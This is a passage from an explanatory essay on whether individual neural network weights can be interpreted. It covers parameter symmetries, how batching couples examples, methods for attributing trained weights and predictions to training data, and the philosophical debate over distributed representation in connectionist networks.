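Suppose a network multiplies its input x by two weights, and the target is 6x. The weights 2 and 3 fit this perfectly, but so do 1 and 6, 0.1 and 60, and −2 and −3. The data determine only the product of the weights. More examples of the same relationship wouldn't determine the individual weights, because all these pairs would fit them too.

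The pair that training finds depends partly on where it starts. With very small updates, the difference between the squares of the two weights stays constant. If both weights start at 1, they both end at about 2.45. If w₁ starts at 1 and w₂ at 4, they end at about 1.45 and 4.14. If both start at 0, neither ever moves, since each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor. For an input of 1, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 6)², and the gradients are

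- for w₁: 2(w₁w₂ − 6) × w₂
- for w₂: 2(w₁w₂ − 6) × w₁.

The quiz network's gradient for w₁ contained w₅ for the same reason.

The mixed second derivative measures how strongly two weights are coupled. It is the rate at which one weight's gradient changes as the other weight changes. For the chain it is 4w₁w₂ − 12, which equals 12 at any perfect fit. At w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, both gradients are zero. Raising w₂ to 3.01 raises the gradient for w₁ to about 0.12, so the next update will change w₁, even though its value needed no change when w₂ was 3.

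If the loss in the two-example model is the sum of the squared errors for P and Q, its mixed second derivative is 2 × (1 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.96. This value depends only on the inputs, and it would be zero if the two columns of inputs were orthogonal. In the chain, the mixed derivative also depends on the weights, so better-chosen inputs can't remove it. It is zero when w₁w₂ is 3 but not at other values, and two weights affect the loss independently only if their mixed derivative is zero everywhere.

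Depth also changes what each weight does in the finished model. In the two-example model, w₁ contributes w₁x₁ whatever the value of w₂, but in the chain a weight has no contribution of its own. Suppose both weights are 2, which gives a product of 4. Raising either one to 2.8 adds 1.6 to the product. Raising both adds 3.84, which is 0.64 more than the sum of the two separate effects. There's no good reason to credit that 0.64 to one weight rather than the other, so the chain's weights lack the functional decomposability that the regression coefficients had after fitting.

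The product w₁w₂, however, is easy to understand. It is the slope of the prediction, and the data determine it exactly. We can therefore explain w₁ and w₂ as a single part, though not separately.

### Different weights, same function

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a parameter space symmetry as a change of weights that leaves the loss unchanged. The survey concentrates first on the strictest kind, which leaves the network's output unchanged for every possible input. The chain has such a symmetry, since multiplying w₁ by any nonzero number and dividing w₂ by the same number doesn't change the output. In wider networks without ReLUs, any invertible matrix can take the place of the number.

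A ReLU allows less freedom. In the quiz network, multiplying the weights into unit A, w₁ and w₂, by 10 makes them 10 and 5, and dividing the weight out of it, w₅, by 10 makes it 0.2. Mira's activation in A rises from 2.5 to 25, but its contribution to her prediction is still 5. The multiplier has to be positive, because a negative one would turn positive sums negative and the ReLU would replace them with zero. If the unit has a bias, the bias must be multiplied by the same number as the incoming weights, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out.

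Rescaling works because the ReLU of ten times a number is ten times the ReLU of that number. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling fails for the sigmoid and tanh, two smooth functions that some networks use instead. Networks with tanh units have a more limited symmetry, in which reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit leaves the network's output the same.

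Hidden units can also swap places without changing the network's predictions, whatever function they apply, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. In the quiz network, swapping A and B means exchanging w₁ with w₃, w₂ with w₄ and w₅ with w₆. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders.

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) concludes that a quantity which changes under such a transformation is not a property of the function the network learned. The size of w₁ is one such quantity. It can be 1 or 10 in networks that behave identically, so a large first-layer weight is not evidence that an input matters.

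But the rescaling leaves other quantities unchanged. The weight w₁ is still twice w₂, so in unit A an hour of revision counts twice as much as an hour of tutoring. The product w₁w₅ is still 2, so each extra hour of revision adds 2 marks through A whenever A is active. The sign of w₁ also stays the same. A convention can remove the arbitrary scale. For example, if the incoming weights of every unit must have length 1, A's become about 0.894 and 0.447, and w₅ becomes about 2.236.

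The freedom to reorder units is even less of a problem for interpretation. If unit A had a describable function, it would have the same function in unit B's position. Researchers can't know before training which unit will have which function, and they can't compare two networks by matching units with the same number, but neither difficulty prevents them from explaining a particular trained network.

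How much freedom remains beyond these symmetries depends on the type of network. Zhao and colleagues report proofs that, under certain conditions, the function of a tanh network determines all its weights except for the order and signs of the units. ReLU networks can have more freedom. For example, a unit that never becomes active can have many different biases without affecting the output. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a full account for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. The weights of many networks are much less arbitrary than a list of symmetries may suggest, but this doesn't make them interpretable, because a weight can have an exact value determined by the network's function and still have no meaning that a person could state.

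Larger networks have the symmetries of their smaller parts. Transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, contain attention heads, which determine how much each position in a text draws on the others. A head does this with two weight matrices, one for "queries" and one for "keys". In the standard design, only their product affects the result, so multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix changes nothing if the other matrix undoes it. A single entry of the query matrix is therefore even less meaningful on its own than w₁ in the quiz network. Again, a natural response is to study the product instead of its factors.

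### What batching adds

People who say that training "mixes the data together" may mean either joint fitting or batching, which have different effects. Joint fitting means that one set of weights has to serve all the examples. Batching determines how many examples' gradients are averaged before each update.

Averaging the loss over a batch keeps each example's gradient independent of the other examples. Software Bits' *Linearity*, an article on why batches are efficient, points out that the gradient of an average loss is the average of the separate gradients. Developers whose hardware cannot hold a batch of 200 examples can therefore process two groups of 100, add the gradients and get the same update.

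In the two-example model, the gradients at the starting weights (0, 0) are (−2, 0) for P and (0, 0) for Q, whether or not P and Q share a batch. Averaging them and using a learning rate of 0.5 moves the weights to (0.5, 0). The prediction for Q rises from 0 to 0.3, so Q's next gradient is (0.36, 0.48). P has affected Q by moving the weights that both examples use, which it would also have done in a batch of its own. The alternating procedure approached (1, −0.75) without ever putting P and Q in the same batch.

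Batch size can still affect the path training takes, as it did for the quiz network's w₅. In a network with many good solutions, it may also affect which of them training reaches.

Using the whole dataset doesn't couple parameters either. In the naive Bayes spam filter, the figure of 0.5 for "prize" came from all 40 spam emails, and it was still a simple count. Training chooses the parameters that make the training emails as probable as possible, which is a single score for the whole model. But the logarithm of that probability is a sum of terms with one parameter each. If p is the proportion of spam emails that contain "prize", its term is

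20 log p + 20 log(1 − p),

which is largest at p = 0.5 whatever value the model has for "winner". The mixed second derivative for any two of the parameters is zero everywhere.

A model's parameters become coupled when how changing one affects the training score depends on the values of the others. Squared error compares the target with a sum of weighted inputs, so changing one weight changes the best values of the others unless the inputs are orthogonal. Hidden layers also multiply weights together, which couples them even when the inputs are orthogonal. Using all the data at once, averaging gradients over a batch, or maximising a single shared score does not by itself couple the parameters.

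### When examples in a batch affect one another

Some training methods make the examples in a batch affect one another directly. The best known is batch normalisation. Before a unit's sums reach the ReLU, it subtracts their batch average from each one and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. Two trained parameters then rescale and shift the result.

Ignoring those two parameters, we can see the effect of batch normalisation on unit A in the quiz network. Mira's sum is 2.5 and Tom's is 1. In a batch of the two, the average is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so Mira's normalised value is 1 and Tom's is −1. If Mira is instead in a batch with a pupil who had three hours of revision and three of tutoring, whose sum is 4.5, the average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1, so Mira's normalised value is −1. After the ReLU, her activation is 1 in the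 first batch and 0 in the second, although neither her inputs nor the weights have changed.

Mira's loss now depends on Tom's inputs, so her gradient does too. According to Software Bits, this means developers can't split a batch and add up the gradients as neatly as before. Batch normalisation creates another symmetry. Doubling w₁ and w₂ doubles every sum in the batch, along with the average and the standard deviation, so the normalised values stay the same. No other weight has to change to compensate, so the overall size of the weights into A no longer matters.

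Batch normalisation was partly a response to the coupling between layers. Fleuret's lecture handout *Batch normalization* quotes the inventors, Ioffe and Szegedy, who wrote that the inputs to each layer keep shifting during training as the weights of earlier layers change. Their method standardises those inputs, but it makes each example's result depend on the other examples in the batch. This dependence usually ends with training, because the finished network normalises with fixed averages and can process each input alone. Transformers generally use layer normalisation, which calculates the average and spread across the units for a single example, so other examples have no effect.

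Contrastive losses create a dependence of another kind. They train a network by comparing its outputs for different examples, for instance by rewarding similar outputs for two versions of the same photograph and different outputs for unrelated photographs. The other examples in the batch often serve as the unrelated ones. A photograph then has no loss of its own, and replacing the others can change the direction in which its output should move. (Some mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few of many subnetworks, also add a penalty that depends on how they distribute a whole batch.)

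Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which the loss depends only on the overlap between the outputs for pairs of examples. If a network's outputs for two photographs are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 0.6. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the overlap is still 0.6. Unlike the earlier symmetries, this rotation changes the network's outputs, but the loss stays the same. The loss therefore does not favor having the first output number represent one property and the second another, even if both properties are present in the outputs as directions.

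## Tracing a weight back to the training examples

Under plain gradient descent, a developer who logs every update can divide each final weight exactly among the training examples, even though all the examples act on the same weights. It is harder to say what an example's share means.

### A complete record of updates

Adding up all the updates in a training run gives

final weights = starting weights + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where cᵢ = −Σₜ ηₜ gᵢ(wₜ).

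Here gᵢ(wₜ) is the gradient of example i's loss at the weights wₜ, and ηₜ is the learning rate at step t divided by the batch size. The sum cᵢ, taken over every step at which example i was in the batch, is example i's credit. Together, the credits account for the whole change in every weight, however many layers the network has.

In the two-example model, P has inputs (1, 0) and target 1, Q has inputs (0.6, 0.8) and target 0, and training on both leads to the weights (1, −0.75). Suppose that training starts at (0, 0) and alternates between them, fitting each one completely before switching:

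| Example | Update | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Q | (−0.36, −0.48) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| P | (0.36, 0) | (1, −0.48) |
| Q | (−0.13, −0.17) | (0.87, −0.65) |
| P | (0.13, 0) | (1, −0.65) |

P's updates to w₁ are 1, 0.36, 0.13 and so on, which add up to 1.5625. Q's add up to −0.5625, so w₁ ends at 1. Training on P alone would also have given w₁ = 1, in a single step. The extra 0.5625 in P's credit comes from repairing the prediction for P each time an update on Q had lowered it. (Putting P and Q in one batch gives the same totals, because only one combination of their inputs adds up to the final weights.)

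We can't use the record of updates to work out what would have happened without a given example. Removing the example would also have changed the later updates, because they depend on weights that the example had already changed.

| Example | Credit in the record | Weights from training on it alone | Difference it makes when added to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1.5625, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) |
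| Q | (−0.5625, −0.75) | (0, 0) | (0, −0.75) |

The record gives P no credit for w₂, although w₂ would have stayed at 0 without P. It also shows Q lowering w₁ by 0.5625, although w₁ would have been 1 without Q. But the record's credits add up to the final weights. The differences in the last column add up to (1, −1.5) instead, because w₂ moves only when both examples are present and the column counts that movement twice.

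In a network with a hidden layer, the credits can also depend on the order of the examples. In the quiz network, after one update on Mira's example and one on Tom's, Mira's credit for w₅ is −0.050 if her example comes first and −0.063 if it comes second.

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the size of each weight's step using a running history of its gradients. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru et al., 2026) points out that an example's effect on an update then depends on earlier batches as well. The update is no longer a simple sum of separate gradients, so each example's contribution is harder to track.

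### Dividing up predictions and progress

Several methods use the record, or something close to it, to explain more than the weights. Pedro Domingos's *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) divides a prediction among the training examples. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with each training example and adding up the results. Domingos proved that, with infinitely small learning steps, the prediction for an input x has the form

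prediction(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where b is the prediction of the untrained model. The path kernel K measures how similarly the predictions for x and for training example xᵢ responded to changes in the weights, added up over the whole of training. The coefficient aᵢ is an average of how strongly the loss was pushing the prediction for example i up or down.

In a linear model, K is the overlap between two inputs multiplied by the length of training. For the input (1, 1), P contributes 1.5625 × 1 = 1.5625 and Q contributes −0.9375 × 1.4 = −1.3125. The prediction is their sum, 0.25, the same value that the weights (1, −0.75) give.

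The formula looks like a comparison with stored examples, but *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) notes that the coefficients aᵢ depend on the input x, so it is debatable whether the result is a kernel machine in the usual sense. Real training also takes steps of finite size. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) handles this by following the weights along each step, and gets an exact representation as a collection of kernel machines. These mathematical results describe a training run that took place, but don't predict a run with other data, because P's coefficient reflects errors that Q helped to cause.

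Loss Change Allocation, the method from Uber, divides the fall in loss among the parameters instead of the examples. For a small update, parameter j's share is

(gradient of the full training loss for j) × (change in j).

In the quiz network, the update on Mira's example lowered w₁ by 0.08. The gradient of the average loss over both pupils was 2 for w₁, so its share of the change in loss is −0.16, the largest of the six. The shares add up to −0.435, but the average loss fell by only about 0.21, because the gradient changed during the step. Averaging the gradient over the path from the old weights to the new ones makes the shares add up exactly to the actual change in loss. This makes it possible to check the accounting, but the shares still don't measure how far the loss would have fallen if w₁ had stayed fixed and the other weights had adapted.

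Nishida and colleagues measure progress by how close the weights are to their final values. An example's contribution is the amount by which its update reduces the squared distance to the final weights. If Δₖ is the update from example k, Δ the update from its whole batch, and θ* and θ the final and current weights, the contribution is

2Δₖ · (θ* − θ) − Δₖ · Δ.

The contributions add up to the progress made by the batch. The last term contains the updates from the other examples, so even this small contribution depends on which other examples were in the batch.

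They applied the measure to 18 training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. Texts about literature tended to move the weights towards their final values early in training, while texts about science and computing did so more in later training. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, almost no examples moved the weights away from their final values in the first half of training, but 8 to 10% did near the end.

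The contributions are estimates, because the checkpoints were a thousand steps apart for most of training. Nishida and colleagues retrained parts of the smallest model, saving every step, and recomputed the contributions. The correlation between the estimates and the recomputed values was 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late. The recomputed values are approximate too, because they assume plain gradient descent and the models were trained with an adaptive optimiser. Distance between weights is also an imperfect measure of progress, because rescaling a ReLU unit can move the weights a long way without changing any prediction.

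### Estimating the effect of removal

The only certain way to find out what an example contributed is to train again without it. Doing this for each of millions of examples would take far too much computation, so researchers have looked for faster ways to estimate an example's contribution.

Influence functions are the best known. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give the standard formula. For a model at the minimum of its average loss over N examples, removing example k changes the weights by about

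(1/N) × H⁻¹gₖ.

Here gₖ is the gradient of example k's loss at the final weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The inverse of H accounts for how the weights would shift to a new minimum of the loss on the remaining examples.

A model with one parameter shows how good the approximation can be. Suppose four pupils score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the model predicts the same score for all of them. The best prediction under squared error is the average, 3. For the pupil who scored 6, the gradient is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6, and the second derivative is 2. The formula estimates that removing this pupil changes the prediction by −6 / (2 × 4) = −0.75, to 2.25. The true average without this pupil is 2. With a hundred pupils, the estimated change would be 1% too small.

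The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training finds it, which isn't true of deep networks. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes a finding by Bae and colleagues that influence functions, as calculated in practice, can track something other than the result of retraining without an example. Researchers have still used influence functions on language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

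Datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and others introduced in 2022, start from actual retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record some output of each one, and fit a linear formula:

output ≈ β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ is 1 if the subset contains example i and 0 if it doesn't.

The coefficient βᵢ estimates how much including example i changes the output on average. Suppose the output is w₂, which is −0.75 after training on both P and Q, and 0 after training on either one alone or on no data. The best linear formula gives each example a coefficient of −0.375 and is wrong by about 0.19 for all four subsets, because a sum of separate effects can't represent a change that needs both examples. A linear formula may do much better when the dataset is large and the output depends a little on many examples.

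The work on datamodels also introduced a test that researchers now apply to other methods. They remove random subsets of the training data, retrain, and compare the actual changes in the model's loss on a test example with the changes the method predicted. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the two. It is 1 if the method puts the subsets in the right order and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

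### Following a change through the training run

Another approach, unrolled differentiation, asks how the final weights would have changed if an example had counted slightly less throughout training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write this as a calculation that runs alongside training. The response r is the rate at which the weights change as example k counts for less. Each step updates it by the rule

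new r = r − ηHr + ηgₖ,

where H is now the Hessian for the current batch, and the last term appears only when example k is in the batch.

Without the middle term, the rule would add up example k's own updates with the sign reversed, and so reproduce the record. The middle term accounts for how the other examples' later updates would have differed. In the alternating run, leaving out the first update on Q would have raised the weights by (0.36, 0.48). But the next update on P sets w₁ to 1 either way, so the response becomes (0, 0.48). After that update, the record still has Q lowering w₁ by 0.36, while the response correctly shows no effect on w₁.

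Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the response approaches the influence function over a long training run, except in directions where the loss is flat. These conditions allow many separate minima, so influence functions are better justified in deep learning than the original derivation suggests.

But both methods describe what happens when an example counts slightly less, and extrapolating from that to removing the example can give a badly wrong answer. If Q counted half as much, training would still end at (1, −0.75), because those weights fit both examples perfectly. The same would be true if Q counted a hundredth as much, although training would take longer. The influence of Q on the fully trained model is therefore zero, but removing Q changes w₂ from −0.75 to 0.

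Recent results on how often this matters in real networks are encouraging. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the exact derivative through the whole training run, working backwards from a test prediction to the importance of every training example. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the data so that the method predicts how one specific model would have turned out, and it estimates the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up the effects of its members.

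MAGIC was tested on a ResNet-9, a small image classifier, by removing random 1% subsets of the training images and retraining. It scored 0.96, while earlier methods scored about 0.25. When Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, was fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset), MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close in absolute size, which the score, a rank correlation, doesn't measure. They became less accurate as the fraction removed rose towards 20%, as expected of a method that extrapolates from small changes.

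*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) measured MAGIC again. For a ResNet-9, the score was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 short passages from children's stories, it was above 0.99 in both cases. Ilyas is an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent replication, but together they are strong evidence that the effect of data can be calculated despite joint training.

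The calculation needs a separate backward pass through training for each test prediction, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes by running each one on a combination of test predictions. With 50 passes for 500 predictions, their best method scored 0.34 on images and 0.39 on stories, well above the alternatives they tried but far below MAGIC.

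MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard training procedures don't. One remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and apply the method only to the later steps, but then it can't trace the influence of data used in the first steps. The method could in principle take a single weight such as w₁ as its output, but the published tests check its predictions of a model's losses on test examples. They therefore measure how well it traces the model's behaviour, and give only indirect evidence about tracing individual weights.

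### Removing groups of examples

Both sets of tests removed examples at random. In practice, someone might want to remove every text by one author or every photograph from one camera, and such examples resemble one another.

Similar examples can hide each other's effects. Suppose the training set contains two copies of P and one of Q. Removing either copy of P leaves the final weights at (1, −0.75), so each copy has an effect of zero, but removing both changes the weights to (0, 0). When adding data, the separate effects can instead total more than the joint effect. Starting from an empty training set, adding either copy of P raises w₁ by 1, but adding both also raises it by only 1.

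Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term to the influence function for each pair of examples in a group. If uₐ and u_b are the influence function's estimates of how two examples shift the weights, the interaction is

κ(a, b) = uₐᵀ H_f u_b,

where H_f is the Hessian of the loss that the researcher wants to predict. The interaction is positive if the two shifts affect that loss in similar ways, and negative if they oppose each other. For classifiers, Heo and colleagues proved that similar examples with the same label tend to be redundant, whereas similar examples with different labels add more together than separately, because they help to locate the boundary between the classes.

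They tested this on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9, using groups of examples chosen to be similar. The ordinary influence function did well on one simple case, but on the harder ones its predictions had almost no correlation with the results of retraining. Adding the pairwise term raised the correlation in all six, by up to 0.67. They did not compare the method with MAGIC.

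The correction is only partial. It accounts for how the loss curves as the weights shift, but it still estimates the shift from a group by adding up the shifts from its members. For the two copies of P, the interaction happens in the weights, so the pairwise term would miss it.

Choosing training examples by their individual influence, without considering how they interact, can work worse than choosing them at random. Heo and colleagues compared ways of choosing 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Random selection scored an average of 63.0 over seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence scored 57.3, apparently because many of them were redundant, and taking interactions into account raised this to 66.9. On one set of school mathematics problems, however, choosing examples that resembled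 the problems worked better.

### The same data, a different run

Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Some of the difference between a model trained with an example and one trained without it may therefore come from this randomness.

Ilyas and Engstrom separate the two sources of error. If f is a model's output after training on some dataset and f̂ is a method's prediction of it, the expected squared error is

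(f̂ − average of f)² + variance of f.

A better method can reduce the first term. The variance comes from the randomness of training, and no method that uses only the dataset can remove it. MAGIC avoids it by fixing the random choices. People studying the training procedure in general can average MAGIC's results over several runs.

*f-INE* (2025) found that three popular older methods (influence functions, TracIn and TRAK) gave inconsistent scores from run to run when the data came in a different order. An example that looks harmless to delete in one run may therefore matter in another.

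Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose studying how an example affects the whole distribution of models that training might produce. In one small regression task, removing a particular training point hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. They also argue that influence functions' poor record at predicting the effect of removing a single example may be mostly due to noise, because removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution so little that it takes many runs to detect the difference.

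Broader patterns seem to be more stable. Nishida and colleagues found the same shift from literature to science in nearly all the Pythia runs they examined, which were trained with different random choices. Changing the order of the data affected the results somewhat more than changing the starting weights. So a claim that scientific texts mattered late in training may hold across runs even when a claim about one text doesn't.

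### Two kinds of opacity

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard distinguishes two ways a network can be opaque. It is inference-opaque if experts can't tell by inspection why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they can't tell by inspection how its parameters came from its training data. He illustrates the distinction with a doctor who diagnoses cancer. She might point to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or say that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

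To find out what causes each kind of opacity, Søgaard takes a model that people consider transparent, such as a small decision tree or naive Bayes classifier, and adds one property. If the model becomes opaque, the property is sufficient for opacity. Size is sufficient for inference-opacity, because nobody can follow a naive Bayes prediction that depends on a million words. But the parameter for each word is still a simple count, so size alone doesn't make the model training-opaque.

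He reaches the opposite result for what he calls incrementality, learning from small batches in a way that depends on their order. A small perceptron (a single-layer network) is easy to read, but its final weights can vary greatly with the order of the examples. He argues that even a network with two parameters is training-opaque, because each parameter reflects a long sequence of updates that nobody has stored. Incremental training therefore makes a network training-opaque, but not necessarily inference-opaque.

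Søgaard makes an exception for incremental procedures, such as ID5R, that are guaranteed to reach the same result whatever the order of the training examples. ID5R builds a decision tree one example at a time.

MAGIC complicates Søgaard's claim about training. Its developers do store the order of the data and can then calculate what a small change to any example would have done. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in keeping records and paying for computation, though the network still isn't transparent by Søgaard's definition, which requires experts to see the connection by inspection.

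His exception also leaves a problem unrelated to order. Training on P and Q ends at the same weights whichever comes first, and a formula gives those weights directly from the data. But the amount of w₁ due to P is 1.5625 according to the record and 1 when measured by removing P. These figures answer different questions, and people have to decide which one they are asking before any method can answer it.

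Søgaard's argument that training history doesn't affect inference-opacity is more persuasive. Networks start with random weights, so there is a tiny chance that one network's starting weights are identical to another's final weights. The first network has seen no data, so its weights can't be traced back to any training examples. Yet the two networks compute the same outputs in the same way, so any explanation of how one works also explains the other.

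If that is right, a weight's dependence on all the training data is no reason to think we can't explain what it does. The case against explaining parameters one at a time has to be based on how the weights depend on one another in the finished network.

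## The argument that a single trained part has no meaning of its own

Philosophers have made this kind of argument in a debate about human beliefs. People ordinarily treat beliefs as separate items. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, without having forgotten anything else. Inspector Clouseau can conclude that the butler is lying because he knows that the village hotel is closed, or because he knows that the morning train no longer runs, and we assume there is a fact about which belief he used. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that a certain kind of neural network contains nothing that could serve as such a belief. They concluded that if human memory works like those networks, which they did not claim, then beliefs as people ordinarily understand them don't exist.

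### Two networks that differ by one proposition

To illustrate the argument, they trained a small network, Network A, to judge whether 16 simple propositions are true. It has 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output, which makes 68 weights and five biases. The first eight inputs encode the animal, and the last eight encode what it is supposed to have:

| Proposition | Animal | Property | Answer |
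|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 | 00110011 | true |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | true |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | false |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for all ten true propositions and below 0.1 for all six false ones. The network also correctly classified some propositions that were not in its training set, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

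Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way, with "Fish have eggs" added to the list. The two networks' weights differed in many places, and they could not match any of the differences to the added proposition. In some older models of memory, by contrast, each proposition is stored as a node with labelled links, so adding a proposition adds a node, which a researcher can delete without disturbing the others. In the trained networks, each weight helped to encode many propositions, and the information about each proposition was spread across many weights. Ramsey and colleagues therefore held that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a role in a particular judgement.

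Networks A and B both store "Dogs have fur", as would countless others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. Ramsey and colleagues also thought that these networks shared no feature that could be described in terms of weights and units.

The input codes in the table allow a small check on the claim about Network B. Inputs 9 and 10 are zero for all 16 of the original propositions and 1 for "Fish have eggs". A weight adds nothing to a sum when its input is zero, so the eight weights from these two inputs to the hidden units affect only one of the 17 answers. These weights do not store the proposition by themselves, since the answer also depends on the weights for fish and on everything after the hidden units. They would also affect the answer to whether dogs have eggs. Still, they are an identifiable part of the network and are clearly connected to eggs. That connection comes from the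 way the inputs were coded, and Ramsey and colleagues were mainly concerned with the network beyond the input layer.

### Replies to the 1990 argument

Critics suggested that the network might store propositions separately in some unnoticed way. A computer can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, and someone who knows the addresses can still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule this out for their networks, and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to the critics to show that separate storage was likely.

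Another suggestion was to identify each belief with a pattern of activations. "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) in the four hidden units of Network A, and other propositions produce other patterns. Ramsey and colleagues replied that people keep their beliefs for years, including while they think about other things, whereas an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the input that produces it. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last. But the same weights underlie all its dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues saw no way for one disposition to contribute to a judgement while another did not.

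In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) accepted that such networks have no separate part for each proposition, but argued that stored information can still have effects of its own when its representation is spread over many weights. She compared this to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists say that the gene causes the disease, and they can be right even if the chemical structure that makes up the gene has no special significance in biochemistry. The example is flawed, because biochemists had traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in haemoglobin in the 1950s, but her general point doesn't depend on it. Egan also questioned whether people lose beliefs one at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him.

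In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), Forster and Saidel challenged the assumption that when the weights and units encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode must be active too. Egan describes their counterexample as a very simple distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted.

The two-weight model with orthogonal inputs shows how this can happen. Its weights, (2.2, −0.4), are the sum of (0.6, 0.8) from the first example and (1.6, −1.2) from the second. Subtracting (0.6, 0.8) removes the memory of the first example and leaves (1.6, −1.2), which predicts 0 for the first input and still predicts the correct value of 2 for the second. We can also tell which memory produces the prediction for the second input, because (0.6, 0.8) contributes 0 and (1.6, −1.2) contributes 2.

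Ramsey answered that the features of Forster and Saidel's model that act separately are not truly distributed, and that the distributed ones do not act separately. He could say the same of the two-weight model, where the memories that act separately are vectors and the single weights mix the memories together. That may be a good defence of a thesis about beliefs, but it suggests that someone who wants to explain a network should look for better parts than single weights. The two-weight example works so neatly only because its inputs are orthogonal and it has no hidden layer. In Network A, by contrast, the codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share six of their eight 1s.

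Even if the 1990 argument succeeds, it shows only that no proposition has a part to itself. A single part could still have a meaning of its own. The naive Bayes spam filter, for example, does not store its classification of any particular email in one place. It combines the parameters for all the words in the email, and it uses each parameter to classify many emails, but the parameter for "prize" still has a clear meaning.

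### Duede on local and holistic content

*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) addresses the meaning of parts more directly. Its first version described deep learning models as highly idealised, while the version revised in 2025 asks how far a model's content can be divided among its parts. Models range from locally semantically decomposable ones, in which individual parts stand for particular aspects of the target (whatever the model is a model of), to holistic ones, in which only the whole model stands for its target. Laura's line for maths marks would be near the local end. Duede places deep networks towards the holistic end because he sees no good reason, in general, to believe that they contain "stable, local subrepresentations". Like the 1990 reply about hidden encodings, this claim depends on the available evidence, so better evidence could overturn it.

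Duede does not accept that stacked layers show a network building complex concepts from simpler ones, though stacking often leads people to expect local meanings. They might expect an image network's first layers to detect edges, the next to combine edges into eyes and wheels, and the last to combine those into faces and cars. But stacking guarantees only that each layer calculates its values from those of the layer before. In the two-layer chain w₂ × w₁ × x, if the target is 6x, the middle value could be 2x, 0.1x or −2x. The second layer uses the middle value in every case, but nothing in the arrangement makes that value a concept. Researchers have to examine a network to find out whether it combines edges into wheels, and the answer may differ between networks.

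His other argument is that if every weight helps to store everything a network learns, then what a unit stands for depends on the rest of the network. Suppose researchers notice that unit A in the quiz network is high for pupils with high predicted marks, and label it "ready for the quiz". The label depends partly on w₅ being positive. If someone changed w₅ from 2 to −2, higher values of A would lower the predicted mark, even though A would respond to revision and tutoring exactly as before.

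A label for one part could become wrong if other parts changed, but the weights of a finished network stay fixed, so a correct label remains correct until someone retrains or edits the network. This dependence on other parts matters more to developers who want to change one part and predict the result, or to apply a label from one network to another.

### Does every weight take part in every output?

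In its general form, the argument against single parts needs three premises:

1. Every weight takes part in every output.
2. Changing one weight changes what all the others contribute.
3. A part has a meaning of its own only if its contribution is stable.

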